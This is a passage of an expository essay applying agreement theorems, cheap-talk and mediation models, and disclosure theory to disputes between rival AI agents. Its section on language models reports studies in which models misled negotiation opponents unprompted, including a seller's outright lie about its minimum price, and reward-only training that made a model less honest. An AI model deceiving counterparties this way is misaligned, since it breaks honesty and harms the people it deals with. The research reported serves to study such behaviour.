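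Suppose A and B have the same complete file on both armies and the same simulator, in which each side wins half the time in the long run. Each runs it 100 times with different random numbers to estimate A's chance of winning. A's estimate will exceed B's by more than 0.20 only about one time in 500, but by more than 0.02 over a third of the time. To reduce the chance that the gap exceeds the total cost of war to 5%, each would need about 34 runs if that cost is 0.20 and about 3,400 if it is 0.02. As with Aaronson's messages, dividing the cost of war by ten multiplies the number of runs needed by a hundred.

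This disagreement should disappear once the agents talk honestly. Both know that the simulator favors neither side on average, so they have no reason to prefer their own runs. If A's runs gave A 56 wins and B's gave A 44, both should pool the results and put A's chance of winning at 0.5.

Suppose the agents use different simulators. Given the same file, A's simulator puts A's chance of winning at 0.65 and B's puts it at 0.35, and further runs do not change either figure. If each agent keeps its own figure after hearing the other's, Hanson's result implies that they also disagree about the average error of at least one simulator. For example, A might believe that B's simulator consistently underrates A's army.

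The agents could investigate this without revealing military secrets by running both simulators on invented armies, or on battles small enough to calculate exactly, and tracing the difference to the step that causes it. Each agent would have to be honest about which simulator it relies on. They might still find no clear answer, because calculating the average error over large battles takes computing power that neither agent has. Aaronson points out that Hanson's result gives no procedure for reaching agreement, even for agents that already agree about everything that does not depend on the state.

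The difference might also come from the agents' assumptions about the world rather than from calculation. For example, A's simulator might have troops retreat after losing a tenth of their number, while B's has them fight on until they lose a third. That is a difference in priors, which Hanson's result excludes.

Weather forecasters face a similar choice between two methods described in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024). One simulates the physics of the atmosphere, and the other uses neural networks trained on past weather. In recent tests, the neural networks did better at low resolution and the simulations did better at high resolution. Forecasters can find out which method works better by checking both against the weather every day, but two agents that simulate a war have no daily results to check against.

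## Why an agreed estimate can still be wrong

Two honest agents can agree exactly on an estimate and still miss something they would know if they combined their information. Suppose A secretly tosses a coin to choose which of two routes to attack, and B secretly tosses a different coin to choose which one to defend. The attack succeeds only on the undefended route. Each agent knows only its own choice, so each puts the chance that the attack will succeed at 1/2. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, because each would have said 1/2 whichever route it had chosen. If they compared plans, they would know the outcome for certain.

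*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) illustrates the same problem with two coin tosses. The example does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which requires commonly known estimates to be equal but not to reflect everything the two sides know. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare among all possible priors, but they may be common in war because each side tries to be unpredictable. If B usually defended the northern route, A would attack the southern one, so B has a reason to be equally likely to defend either.

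### Substitutes and complements

Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, and complements if each is worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes because they provide much of the same information. Temperature and dew point are complements because neither is much use alone, but rain is likely when they are close together.

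One measure of information's value is how much it reduces a forecast's average squared error. If A is equally likely to win or lose, a forecast without information has an average squared error of 0.25. The table shows the reduction for the attack routes, the two-type example, and a dispute in which A wins only if its new missile works. In the missile dispute, each side has a report that is right 80% of the time, and the two reports err independently.

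| What the sides know | Reduction from A's information alone | From B's alone | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on one missile | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Their own strength (two-type example) | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| Their own route | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The missile reports are substitutes because together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values, while the routes are complements. In the two-type example, the combined value equals that sum, so the example is on the boundary between substitutes and complements.

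Kong and Schoenebeck use a narrower definition. They call signals substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is known, and complements if they are independent before it is known. The two sides' strengths are complements by this definition, because A's strength reveals nothing about B's, but the effect is tiny. Kong and Schoenebeck measure information in bits, and by that measure the two strengths provide 0.139 bits about the outcome together, compared with 0.132 when their separate values are added. The two routes provide one bit together and nothing separately.

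### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that if agents whose signals are substitutes agree on an estimate, it is accurate, meaning close to the one they would reach by pooling everything they know. Such an estimate may still be far from the truth, for instance if the agents relied on the same mistaken intelligence report.

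The rectangle substitutes condition requires that, at every stage of any conversation the agents might have, agent A's private information is worth no more to someone who already knows agent B's than to an outsider who has only heard the conversation.

The agreed estimate can be wrong even if the condition holds at the start. Suppose both sides can see the weather, but neither knows which route the other has chosen to attack or defend. A's chance of winning averages 0.7 in good weather and 0.3 in bad. Attacking the undefended route adds 0.1 to that chance, and attacking the defended one subtracts 0.1. Before anyone speaks, A's information is mostly a substitute for B's, because both know the weather and it matters more than the routes. But in good weather both sides say 0.7, and after that only the routes remain hidden. They agree on 0.7, although pooling their information would give 0.8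 if A is attacking the undefended route and 0.6 if it is attacking the defended one.

Frongillo and colleagues show that if the condition holds and the average squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3).

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the estimates are nearly always close, B can usually guess which interval contains A's estimate, so learning the interval would hardly change B's view. An outsider who knew the interval would gain little from the rest of A's information, because it could move the outsider's estimate only within that interval. Under the substitutes condition, the rest helps B no more than it helps the outsider, so B must already be close to the pooled estimate. This step fails for the attack routes, because A's route is useless to an outsider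 but would let B work out who will win.

Because of the cube root, the typical gap between the two estimates must be no more than about 0.00006 to guarantee that the typical distance from the pooled estimate is at most 0.1. This is a worst case, but in both the missile dispute and the two-type example, a single exchange of exact estimates pools all the relevant information.

The guarantee applies only when the two sides' estimates agree on average over the prior, so a coincidence in one case is not enough. In the two-type example, when only A is strong, both sides start at 0.65 although the pooled estimate is 0.8. They do not meet the theorem's standard for agreement, because their estimates would have differed by 0.30 if they had been equally matched.

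Frongillo and colleagues also show that under their condition, agents who nearly agree will continue to do so, although less closely. If the condition fails by a small amount δ, the limit on the average squared distance rises by δ.

Two estimates of a rare event can be close in squared distance even when the agents seriously disagree. If one agent puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and the other at one in a hundred, the squared gap is tiny, though they would probably want very different precautions. Frongillo and colleagues extend their theorem to other measures of error, including one under which these estimates are far apart.

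Kong and Schoenebeck independently proved a similar result for any number of agents whose signals are independent once the outcome is known. If no agent has more than ε bits of private information left about the outcome, n agents together have at most nε bits left. In the missile dispute, a favorable report gives odds of 4 to 1 that the missile works. If B has a favorable report and infers from A's estimate that A has one too, B can multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

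### Matching the best simple rule

Rivals may not know whether their pieces of information are substitutes. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) avoids assuming that they are by setting a lower target. It compares the agreed forecast with the best rule of a chosen type that uses both sides' information. A linear rule, for example, multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds the results.

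The rules must satisfy a condition called weak learning. Whenever a rule that uses both sides' information beats the best constant forecast, some rule that uses only A's or only B's information must also beat that forecast, though possibly by much less. If the joint rule lowers the average squared error by γ, the one-sided rule must lower it by at least w(γ), where w is a fixed increasing function.

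Collina and colleagues prove that after K rounds of conversation, two Bayesians with a common prior have an average squared error that exceeds the best joint rule's by at most an amount of order w⁻¹(K^(−1/3)). Here w⁻¹ is the inverse of w, and it converts a one-sided improvement into a joint one. For linear rules with bounded weights, w(γ) is γ²/(16C²), where C limits the size of the forecasts before a constant is added. The bound is then of order C/K^(1/6) for any prior, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

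How useful this is depends on how accurate a simple rule can be. In the two-type example, the pooled estimate is linear. It equals 0.5, plus 0.15 if A is strong or minus 0.15 if A is weak, with the signs reversed for B. Given enough rounds, the agreed estimate will therefore be as accurate as one based on the pooled data. For the attack routes, however, the best linear rule always gives 1/2, so the two sides match it immediately without learning anything.

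A rule that checked whether the two routes were the same would forecast perfectly, but adding it to the joint rules would violate the weak learning condition, because neither side alone can beat 1/2. Collina and colleagues prove that whenever this condition fails, there are cases where neither side can improve the forecast with its own rules but a joint rule can.

Weak learning is a looser condition than substitutes. Suppose B has a sensor reading that helps to predict the battle, but the sensor has a fault whose size only A knows. The fault alone predicts nothing, so A's opening forecast is the same whatever the fault's size, and no formula for combining the two opening forecasts can correct the error. But if B announces its forecast first, A can work out the reading from it and subtract the fault. Collina and colleagues use a case like this to show that conversation can correct errors that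 averaging forecasts cannot. They also give algorithms for agents without a common prior, but these algorithms, like conversation calibration, need a long series of cases with known outcomes.

Agents can reach a poor agreement even when the missing information would be quick to send. Bedaywi and colleagues construct problems in which agents with a shared goal immediately agree on an action that earns a reward of only 2^(−c/2), where c is the number of bits the best protocol needs. If c is 10, the reward is about 0.03 out of a maximum of 1. In the attack-route example, one bit from each side would be enough for certainty.

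### Plans that lose their value when shared

Rivals have a good reason to withhold those two bits. If A reveals its route, B can move its defenses there, and if B reveals which route it has defended, A can attack the other one. The table is for a case in which war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 and both sides know what has happened.

| Before the war | A's chance of winning | Settlement range (A's share) |
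|---|---|---|
| Both plans stay secret | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| B learns A's route and moves its defenses | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| A learns B's plan and attacks the other route | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

In Aumann's model, sharing information changes what people believe about a fixed set of facts, but here it changes the facts too, because each side can respond by changing its plan. If both sides revealed their plans and then secretly made new ones, both their estimates would return to 1/2. The agreed estimate leaves out what the sides could learn by comparing plans, but it may still be the best basis for a settlement as long as the plans stay secret.

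A trusted mediator could not easily use the plans either. If it heard both plans and proposed a share of 0.95 for A, B would infer that A was about to attack the undefended route and could defend it in time. Asking more detailed questions can also reveal a plan. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, a 2025 paper, studies what someone combining forecasts can gain by asking for more than each expert's expectation. We could ask A how likely it would be to win if B had defended the northern route, but the answer would reveal A's route.

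Cyberattacks can have the same structure. A may know of a flaw in a type of software, while only B knows which of its own systems still have it. If A describes the flaw to prove that its threat is real, B can repair it. Other facts, such as how many troops a side has, may remain true and useful after the other side learns them, although proving them without giving away secrets is a separate problem.

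Agents may withhold complements even when they have nothing to fear from disclosure. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a prediction market that pays each trader for improving its forecast and lets the first trader act both before and after the second. With the missile reports, the first trader expects to earn 0.28 by revealing their report immediately and 0.18 by waiting for the second trader to reveal theirs. With the routes, the first trader would earn nothing by going first and 1 by going last, provided the second trader reveals the route itself and not just an estimate of 1/2. Chen and Waggoner prove more generally that traders whose signals are strong enough complements delay as long as they can. Developers who paid forecasting agents this way would reward them for withholding information.

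### How long the settlement lasts

While neither side knows the other's plan, both prefer an equal split to war. This can change if A discovers which route B has defended. A would then expect 0.9 from war, but B, unaware of the discovery, would still think an equal split is reasonable.

Even if B suspects a leak, it may not prevent the war. Suppose B can no longer move its defenses, makes one final offer, and thinks there is a probability s that A knows its plan. An uninformed A will accept 0.4, while an informed A wants 0.9. If B offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when A is uninformed and gets −0.1 when A is informed and attacks, which averages 0.6 − 0.7s. If B offers 0.9, it keeps 0.1 for certain. B therefore offers 0.4 unless s is above about 0.71, and that offer leads to war whenever A is informed.

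AI agents might make such discoveries more likely. If both sides used copies of one model to plan their operations, each might predict the other's plan by querying its own copy. They could guard against this by using private random numbers to choose between the routes.

A settlement can also hold after one side learns something new, then fail when it learns a second thing. Suppose A has accepted an equal split and would attack only if it put its chance of winning above 0.6. It could obtain two independent reports about who would win, each right 58% of the time. One favorable report would raise its estimate to 0.58, too low for it to attack, but two would raise it to 0.66. The reports are therefore complements for deciding whether to fight, even though they are substitutes for estimating the odds. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) proves more generally that if one source could not change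 a decision by itself, consulting it never makes a second source less valuable for that decision. So if A keeps the peace after a leak, B cannot assume that the leak was harmless.

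## Why an agent would misstate its strength

Exchanging estimates leads two strong sides to agree only if both report honestly. Rivals have a reason not to when the terms of a settlement depend on what each side says about its strength, since a side may get a larger share by overstating it in its forecast.

In the two-type example, suppose each side announces whether it is strong and believes the other's announcement. They then divide the prize according to the chances of winning that the announcements imply. The table shows what a weak A receives if B tells the truth.

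| B's type | A admits that it is weak | A claims to be strong | A's gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A weak side gains 0.3 by claiming to be strong, whatever its opponent's strength, and a strong side gains nothing by claiming to be weak. Every side therefore claims to be strong, so the claims carry no information. A strong side still values war at 0.55, which is more than half the prize.

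A weak agent A can lie about its forecast instead of its army. If it announces a 0.65 chance of winning when its true estimate is 0.35, it gets the same result as if it had claimed a stronger army. Losing a war would not expose the lie, because a side with a 0.65 chance of winning still loses about a third of the time.

### Why rivals ignore cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Fearon added such a message to his model in which A decides how much territory to seize and B decides whether to fight back. A is unsure how strong B is or how much B minds the losses of war. Before A decides, B can announce which interests it would fight for. Fearon proved that in any equilibrium where A does not choose at random, A seizes the same amount of territory whatever B says, so the risk of war is the same as if B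 had said nothing.

If an announcement persuaded A to seize less, every B would make it, including a B that did not intend to fight, so A would learn nothing from it.

An incentive to bluff can make a rival disregard even a true warning. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

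Fearon allows that there are exceptions, since talk can matter if the same parties have enough similar disputes to make a reputation worth protecting, and in some bargaining models talk alone can show that a party is ready to negotiate seriously. Two AI agents that settled thousands of minor disputes might therefore be honest in most of them, though perhaps not in one so important that winning it was worth losing the other side's trust.

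### When a side hides its strength

Sometimes a side prefers to look weaker than it is. Japan was willing to compromise with Russia before the war of 1904, and it might have won better terms by convincing the Russians that their chances were worse than they thought. Fearon explains that Japan could not do this because the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have helped Russia counter the plan.

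In a version of the two-type example, suppose that A is strong only because it has planned a surprise attack, and that it knows B is weak. If A keeps the plan secret and fights, it wins with probability 0.8 and gets 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for the cost of war. If it reveals the plan, B prepares, A's chance of winning falls to x, and they settle on a share of x for A. A gains by revealing the plan only if x is above 0.7, which means that B's preparations must reduce A's chance of winning by less than 0.1. If war cost A only 0.01, the reduction would have to be less than 0.01.

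Leaders may also hide their intentions for political reasons. In July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans against Serbia. He feared that if Germany looked like the aggressor, he could lose the support of the Social Democrats and turn British opinion against him. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do if war came. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

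Some sides exaggerate their strength and others conceal it, so a rival that hears a low forecast cannot tell whether it comes from a weak side being honest or a strong side planning a surprise. If every side exaggerated by a known amount, the rival could subtract that amount from each forecast.

### The least war that honest reporting requires

The sides could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by making a claim of strength risky. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) calculates the lowest chance of war that an arrangement of this kind can achieve. Each side reports whether it is strong or weak, and a rule fixed in advance determines whether the two reports lead to a proposed division or a war. The analysis can consider only rules under which both sides prefer to tell the truth, because Roger Myerson showed that for any rule under which people lie, there is a truthful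 one with the same outcomes.

The two-type example is a special case of their model. Suppose the prize is split equally when the reports match, and the side that reports strength gets a share b when the reports differ. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of peace when zero, one or two sides report strength.

A strong side can always refuse to take part and fight, which is worth 0.55 on average. Against a weak opponent, peace gives it b instead of 0.7, and against a strong one, 0.5 instead of 0.4. Since the two opponents are equally likely, it will take part if

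p₁(b − 0.7) + 0.1p₂ ≥ 0

A weak side must not gain by lying. If it tells the truth, peace is worth 0.1 more than war against a weak opponent (0.5 instead of 0.4) and 0.9 − b more against a strong one (1 − b instead of 0.1). If it lies, peace is worth b − 0.4 more than war against a weak opponent and 0.4 more against a strong one. It will therefore tell the truth if

0.1p₀ + p₁(0.9 − b) ≥ p₁(b − 0.4) + 0.4p₂

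Adding twice the first condition to the second eliminates b and leaves

p₁ + 2p₂ ≤ p₀

Since p₀ cannot be more than 1, there is a trade-off between peace for unequal pairs and peace for two strong sides. Unequal pairs are twice as common, and keeping the peace between them uses up half as much of the limit. The best choice is therefore p₀ = 1, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. Two strong sides always fight and no other pair does, so war happens in a quarter of cases. The first condition then requires b to be at least 0.7 and the second at most 0.7, so an unequal pair must split the prize 0.7 to 0.3.

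| Opponent | Weak side tells the truth | Weak side claims to be strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

By lying, a weak side now gains 0.2 against a weak opponent and loses 0.2 against a strong one, so it has no reason to lie.

War occurs in a quarter of cases, compared with three-quarters when either side could attack and peace meant an equal split. But agreement doesn't prevent the remaining wars. When two strong sides fight, each knows that the other is strong, and both put A's chance of winning at 0.5. Both would prefer an equal split, yet each attacks because it expects the other to. If they settled instead, weak sides would have a reason to claim strength, and the reports would become worthless again. These wars would be unnecessary only if each side could check the other's report.

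### Signals that a weak side would not copy

An agent can also make a claim believable by backing it with an action that uses resources or carries risk. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader politically if they proved false.

Expense alone does not stop a weak side from copying the action. Suppose each side's share of the prize again equals its apparent chance of winning, and the opponent's type is already clear. A weak side would pay up to 0.3 to pass for strong. A strong side would pay only 0.1 to avoid being mistaken for weak, because it could reject the poor terms and fight. Fighting is worth 0.55 to it on average, and a settlement that recognized its strength would be worth 0.65. A purely financial signal would therefore prove strength only if it cost a strong side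 at most 0.1 and a weak side at least 0.3. Destroying money or computing power would not meet this condition, because it would cost both sides the same, but fielding a large force might cost much less for a side that already had one.

The risk of war is a better signal because war is worth more to a strong side than to a weak one. But when B could prove its strength only by mobilizing, mobilization had to carry at least a three-in-four chance of war. Under the reporting rule, a one-in-two chance is enough because a claim of strength risks war only if the opponent makes the same claim. The rule also reduces the gain from lying, since a side that claims to be strong gets 0.7 instead of 0.8 against a weak opponent.

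Fearon points out that costly signals may make war more likely overall. A state can use war itself as the signal. A rising power may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others think, and a small country such as Finland may fight a losing war against a much larger one to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer.

### What a mediator can add

The best reporting rule for the two-type example needs no mediator. The two sides could hold a peace conference, announce their types to each other, and agree beforehand to end the talks if both claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator becomes useful when strong sides are more common, or when war is so costly that even beating a weak opponent would gain a strong side little. Changing only how common strong sides are, their conditions give these rates of war:

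| Chance that each side is strong | War with truthful direct talks | War with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 33% | 8% |

If the chance is at least two-thirds, a strong side values war at no more than half the prize, so an equal split prevents war without any reports.

The case in which each side is strong with probability 0.6 shows what the mediator does. In direct talks, a strong side whose opponent admits weakness knows it could get 0.7 by fighting, so it will accept no less. A weak side can therefore gain a lot by pretending to be strong. Deterring this requires two strong sides to fight five times out of six.

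A mediator can meet each side privately and keep what it learns secret. When one side is strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak side two-thirds of the time, and an equal split otherwise. It also proposes an equal split to some pairs of strong sides, so a strong side that receives this proposal cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. It puts the chance that the opponent is weak at one-third, which makes war worth exactly 0.5, so it is willing to accept. A side that claims to be strong now gets about 0.63 on average against a weak opponent instead of 0.7. This makes lying less tempting, so two strong sides need to fight only five times out of nine.

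Hörner and colleagues prove that this mediator, who cannot force anyone to accept a proposal, prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can. They also cite records showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1990.

The result requires the mediator to commit to sometimes walking away when both sides say they are strong. This commitment would be hard to keep, because the mediator knows that both sides would accept an equal split. Hörner and colleagues concede that if a mediator cannot bind itself in this way, mediation may be no more effective than direct talks. A software mediator might follow a fixed rule more reliably than a diplomat would, but its operators or the two sides could still restart the talks after it quit.

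A mediator's advantage also depends on what the sides are hiding. In work from 2009 and 2010, Fey and Ramsay found that private meetings with a mediator were no better than direct talks when each side's secret was how much it minded the costs of war. Unlike A's strength, how much A minds those costs does not affect what B would get by fighting.

### What language models do with private information

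Experiments on buying and selling provide some evidence on whether AI agents would misstate what they know, because a buyer has a reason to hide how much it would pay and a seller has a reason to hide how little it would accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both agents made an offer and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a price that suited both always existed.

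Each model took part in 320 negotiations, 80 in each of four conditions: both agents were given both limits, only the seller was, only the buyer was, or each was given only its own. GPT-5.2, which was given both limits, then read the messages and scored the agents from 0 to 4 on honesty and credulity. An honesty score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading claim, and 2 withholding information without misleading. A credulity score of 2 meant judging the other side's claims critically, and 3 meant tending to trust them.

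The table shows the averages for negotiations in which only one side knew both limits. The first figure in each cell is for an informed seller, and the second is for an informed buyer.

| Model | Honesty of the informed side | Credulity of the uninformed side | Uninformed side's share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09, 1.02 | 2.58, 2.59 | 70%, 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 | 69%, 64% |
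| GPT-5.2 | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 | 66%, 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 | 59%, 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 | 58%, 64% |

All five models misled their opponents without being told to, although Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies were rare. In one such lie, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it could not go below $2.30, and it got that price. This happened in the condition where each side knew only its own limit. The scores are averages, so they do not show how often each kind of deception occurred. A single model assigned all the scores, including those for its own negotiations.

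The uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, but they still got more than half of the gains in every row of the table, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that uninformed agents made ambitious opening offers and informed agents conceded towards them. The informed side gave up more, so the researchers cannot be right when they elsewhere attribute the uneven prices to concessions by credulous agents. Credulity was lower, between 1.44 and 2.05, when each side knew only its own limit.

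Reinforcement learning that rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, only for its gains from trade made it less honest. A trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. A trained seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of that gap, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the method that had the larger effect, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The trained seller also closed fewer deals. In a dispute between states, the equivalent would be an agent that wins better terms when talks succeed but causes more of them to fail.

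*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over how many units a buyer would order and what it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the seller considered each equally likely. The buyer had an incentive to look weak, because the seller would ask for less if it thought demand was low. A buyer whose demand really was low could support its claim by ordering fewer units, which would cost a high-demand buyer more in lost sales.

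Liang and Xu classified the buyers' tactics turn by turn in the main set of negotiations. High-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones in 14% of turns on average, while low-demand buyers tried to signal their true type in 65%. When buyers moved first, their opening orders largely revealed their demand, averaging 78 units when it was high and 42 when it was low. This is close to what theory predicts for buyers that make the first offer, so the low rate of deception doesn't necessarily show that the models were honest. But the models disguised high demand least often when the buyer was impatient, which is when theory predicts they would do it most.

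Some models also appealed to fairness in their messages while pursuing their own profit in their private reasoning. How often they did this depended on the developer and the role. Google's models did it 9 percentage points less often as buyers than as sellers, while Alibaba's did it more often as buyers, by a similar amount.

When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, without messages, the rate of agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the buyer's average share of the gains barely changed. Five of the nine models showed no detectable shift in how they divided the gains, while two of OpenAI's shifted in the buyer's favor and two of Google's in the seller's. The comparison suggests that talk had no consistent effect on who got the better deal. It does not measure how far sellers believed claims about demand, because messages can contain much else.

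False information could help an agent, however, when both agents had to accept it as true. Liang and Xu gave both agents a figure for each side's patience, and varied it while keeping the real cost of delay to the agent's owner fixed. When that cost was moderately high, seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers if the figure exaggerated their patience. This resembles the first version of the two-type example, in which a weak side gains because its opponent believes whatever it says.

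### How far trade resembles a threat of force

A price limit, much like the value of war, determines the worst terms an agent should accept, and the agent usually does better if its opponent misjudges what those terms are. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that language models would misstate a country's strength if this seemed useful, perhaps without being told to. They are a poor guide to how often models would do this or how well it would work.

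In both experiments, an agent that failed to reach a deal gained nothing, whatever the other side's secret was. A seller that learns a buyer's limit knows how much it can demand, but learns nothing about what it would get if the talks failed. A side that learns its rival is weak learns both that it can demand more and that it would do better in a war. The experiments are therefore closer to a dispute in which the sides hide how much they mind the costs of war than to one in which they hide their strength.

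The agents in both experiments could also work out from their instructions that a profitable deal existed, whereas two strong sides in a conflict may see no division that satisfies both. An agent caught bluffing could at worst lose the sale, but a weak side that claims to be strong may end up in a war it will probably lose.

These markets also have no real equivalent of surprise. A seller that reveals it would accept $1.32 for a loaf may get a lower price, but the loaf still costs the seller the same.

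## Checking claims by disclosure and inspection

Under the best reporting rule for the two-type example, two strong sides always fight. They would not need to if each could check the other's report. An army can hold an exercise in front of foreign observers, and an AI agent might let its rival read its code. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, meaning that a side can withhold information but cannot pass off false information as true. Rivals may not choose to disclose anything, even when they can.

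### Why silence can reveal weakness

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller who cannot lie and can prove the truth at no cost. Suppose the seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and can print any true statement on the label. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude from a blank label that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the exact number.

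In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can leave facts out but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about anything he omits, so he discloses everything that matters to them.

This process, known as unravelling, could also happen in a dispute. Suppose everyone knows A's strength, and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. B knows which, and the two sides settle by giving B a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance.

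| Types of B that stay silent | Share that a silent B receives | Types that gain by giving proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

In the two-type example, this takes only one step. Strong sides prove their strength, so anyone who stays silent must be weak. If the sides then divide the prize according to the true odds, a strong side gets 0.65 on average instead of the 0.55 it would get from war, and a weak side gets 0.35 instead of 0.25. Nobody fights, whereas the best rule for unverified reports led to war a quarter of the time.

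### What stops unravelling

Proving strength may cost more than it is worth. As with costly signals, a strong side in the two-type example would accept a cost of at most 0.1 to prove its strength, because that is what war would cost it. If war cost it only 0.01, the limit would be 0.01.

Some facts are impractical to prove. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient years of medical training. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that is too vague to check. Grossman suggests that a warranty can sometimes replace proof, because buyers can see whether a car breaks down even if they cannot judge how well the manufacturer built it. A state might similarly offer to give up some territory if its new missile failed a public test.

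The listener must also be able to tell when something is missing. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Foreign inspectors who saw an army's ten best brigades would need to know how many others it had. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. An AI agent that could read only part of a rival's records would face the same problem.

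Unravelling can also fail if a silent side might have no proof to give, as Dye showed in 1985. In the version of the two-type example where everyone knows that A is strong and A makes a single offer, both types of B accept 0.4, but only a weak B accepts 0.1. A prefers the low offer if the chance that B is strong is below 0.6. Suppose four out of five strong Bs can prove their strength, and that they do so because they lose nothing by it.

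| Chance that B is strong | Chance that a silent B is strong | War if no B can give proof | War if most strong Bs can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0% | 14% |

In the second row, the ability to give proof causes wars. When B cannot give proof, A thinks B is probably strong and offers 0.4 to be safe. Once most strong Bs give proof, A treats silence as a sign of weakness and offers 0.1, so a strong B without proof fights. B's average payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.31. There is also a peaceful equilibrium in which nobody gives proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that in some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence does worse than it would if it could not.

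### How highly capable agents could still fight

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses disclosure as part of a broader account of conflict between AI systems. It is the next post in the 2022 LessWrong series that began by questioning whether advanced AI would be extremely good at cooperating. Clifton calls a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for every agent involved, and lists the ways expected utility maximizers could end up in one. The last column of the table applies the list to disclosure.

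| Cause | Example | Would disclosing all private information be enough to allow peace? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose | Each side's military strength | Yes |
| Inability to commit | A country attacks before its rival grows stronger | No |
| A prize that the agents can neither divide nor assign by lottery | A holy site | No |
| Settling into a bad equilibrium | Each side attacks because it expects the other to | No |
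| Miscoordination | Both sides commit in advance to incompatible demands | No |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | An agent suspects that its rival punishes agents willing to cooperate | No |

Clifton argues informally that this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. The argument relies on a result by Kalai and colleagues (2010). If agents have no private information, can make commitments that depend on one another's, and can use a shared lottery, then they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must have private information, be unable to make such commitments, or lack a shared lottery. The other causes apply when an efficient equilibrium exists but the agents fail to reach it.

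The list leaves out agents for whom conflict is not a loss, such as one that values harming its rival as an end in itself. Clifton considers extreme cases unlikely, but milder spite would make other causes of conflict more dangerous. If each side in the two-type example valued a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself, the settlement range at agreed odds would shrink from 0.20 to about 0.07.

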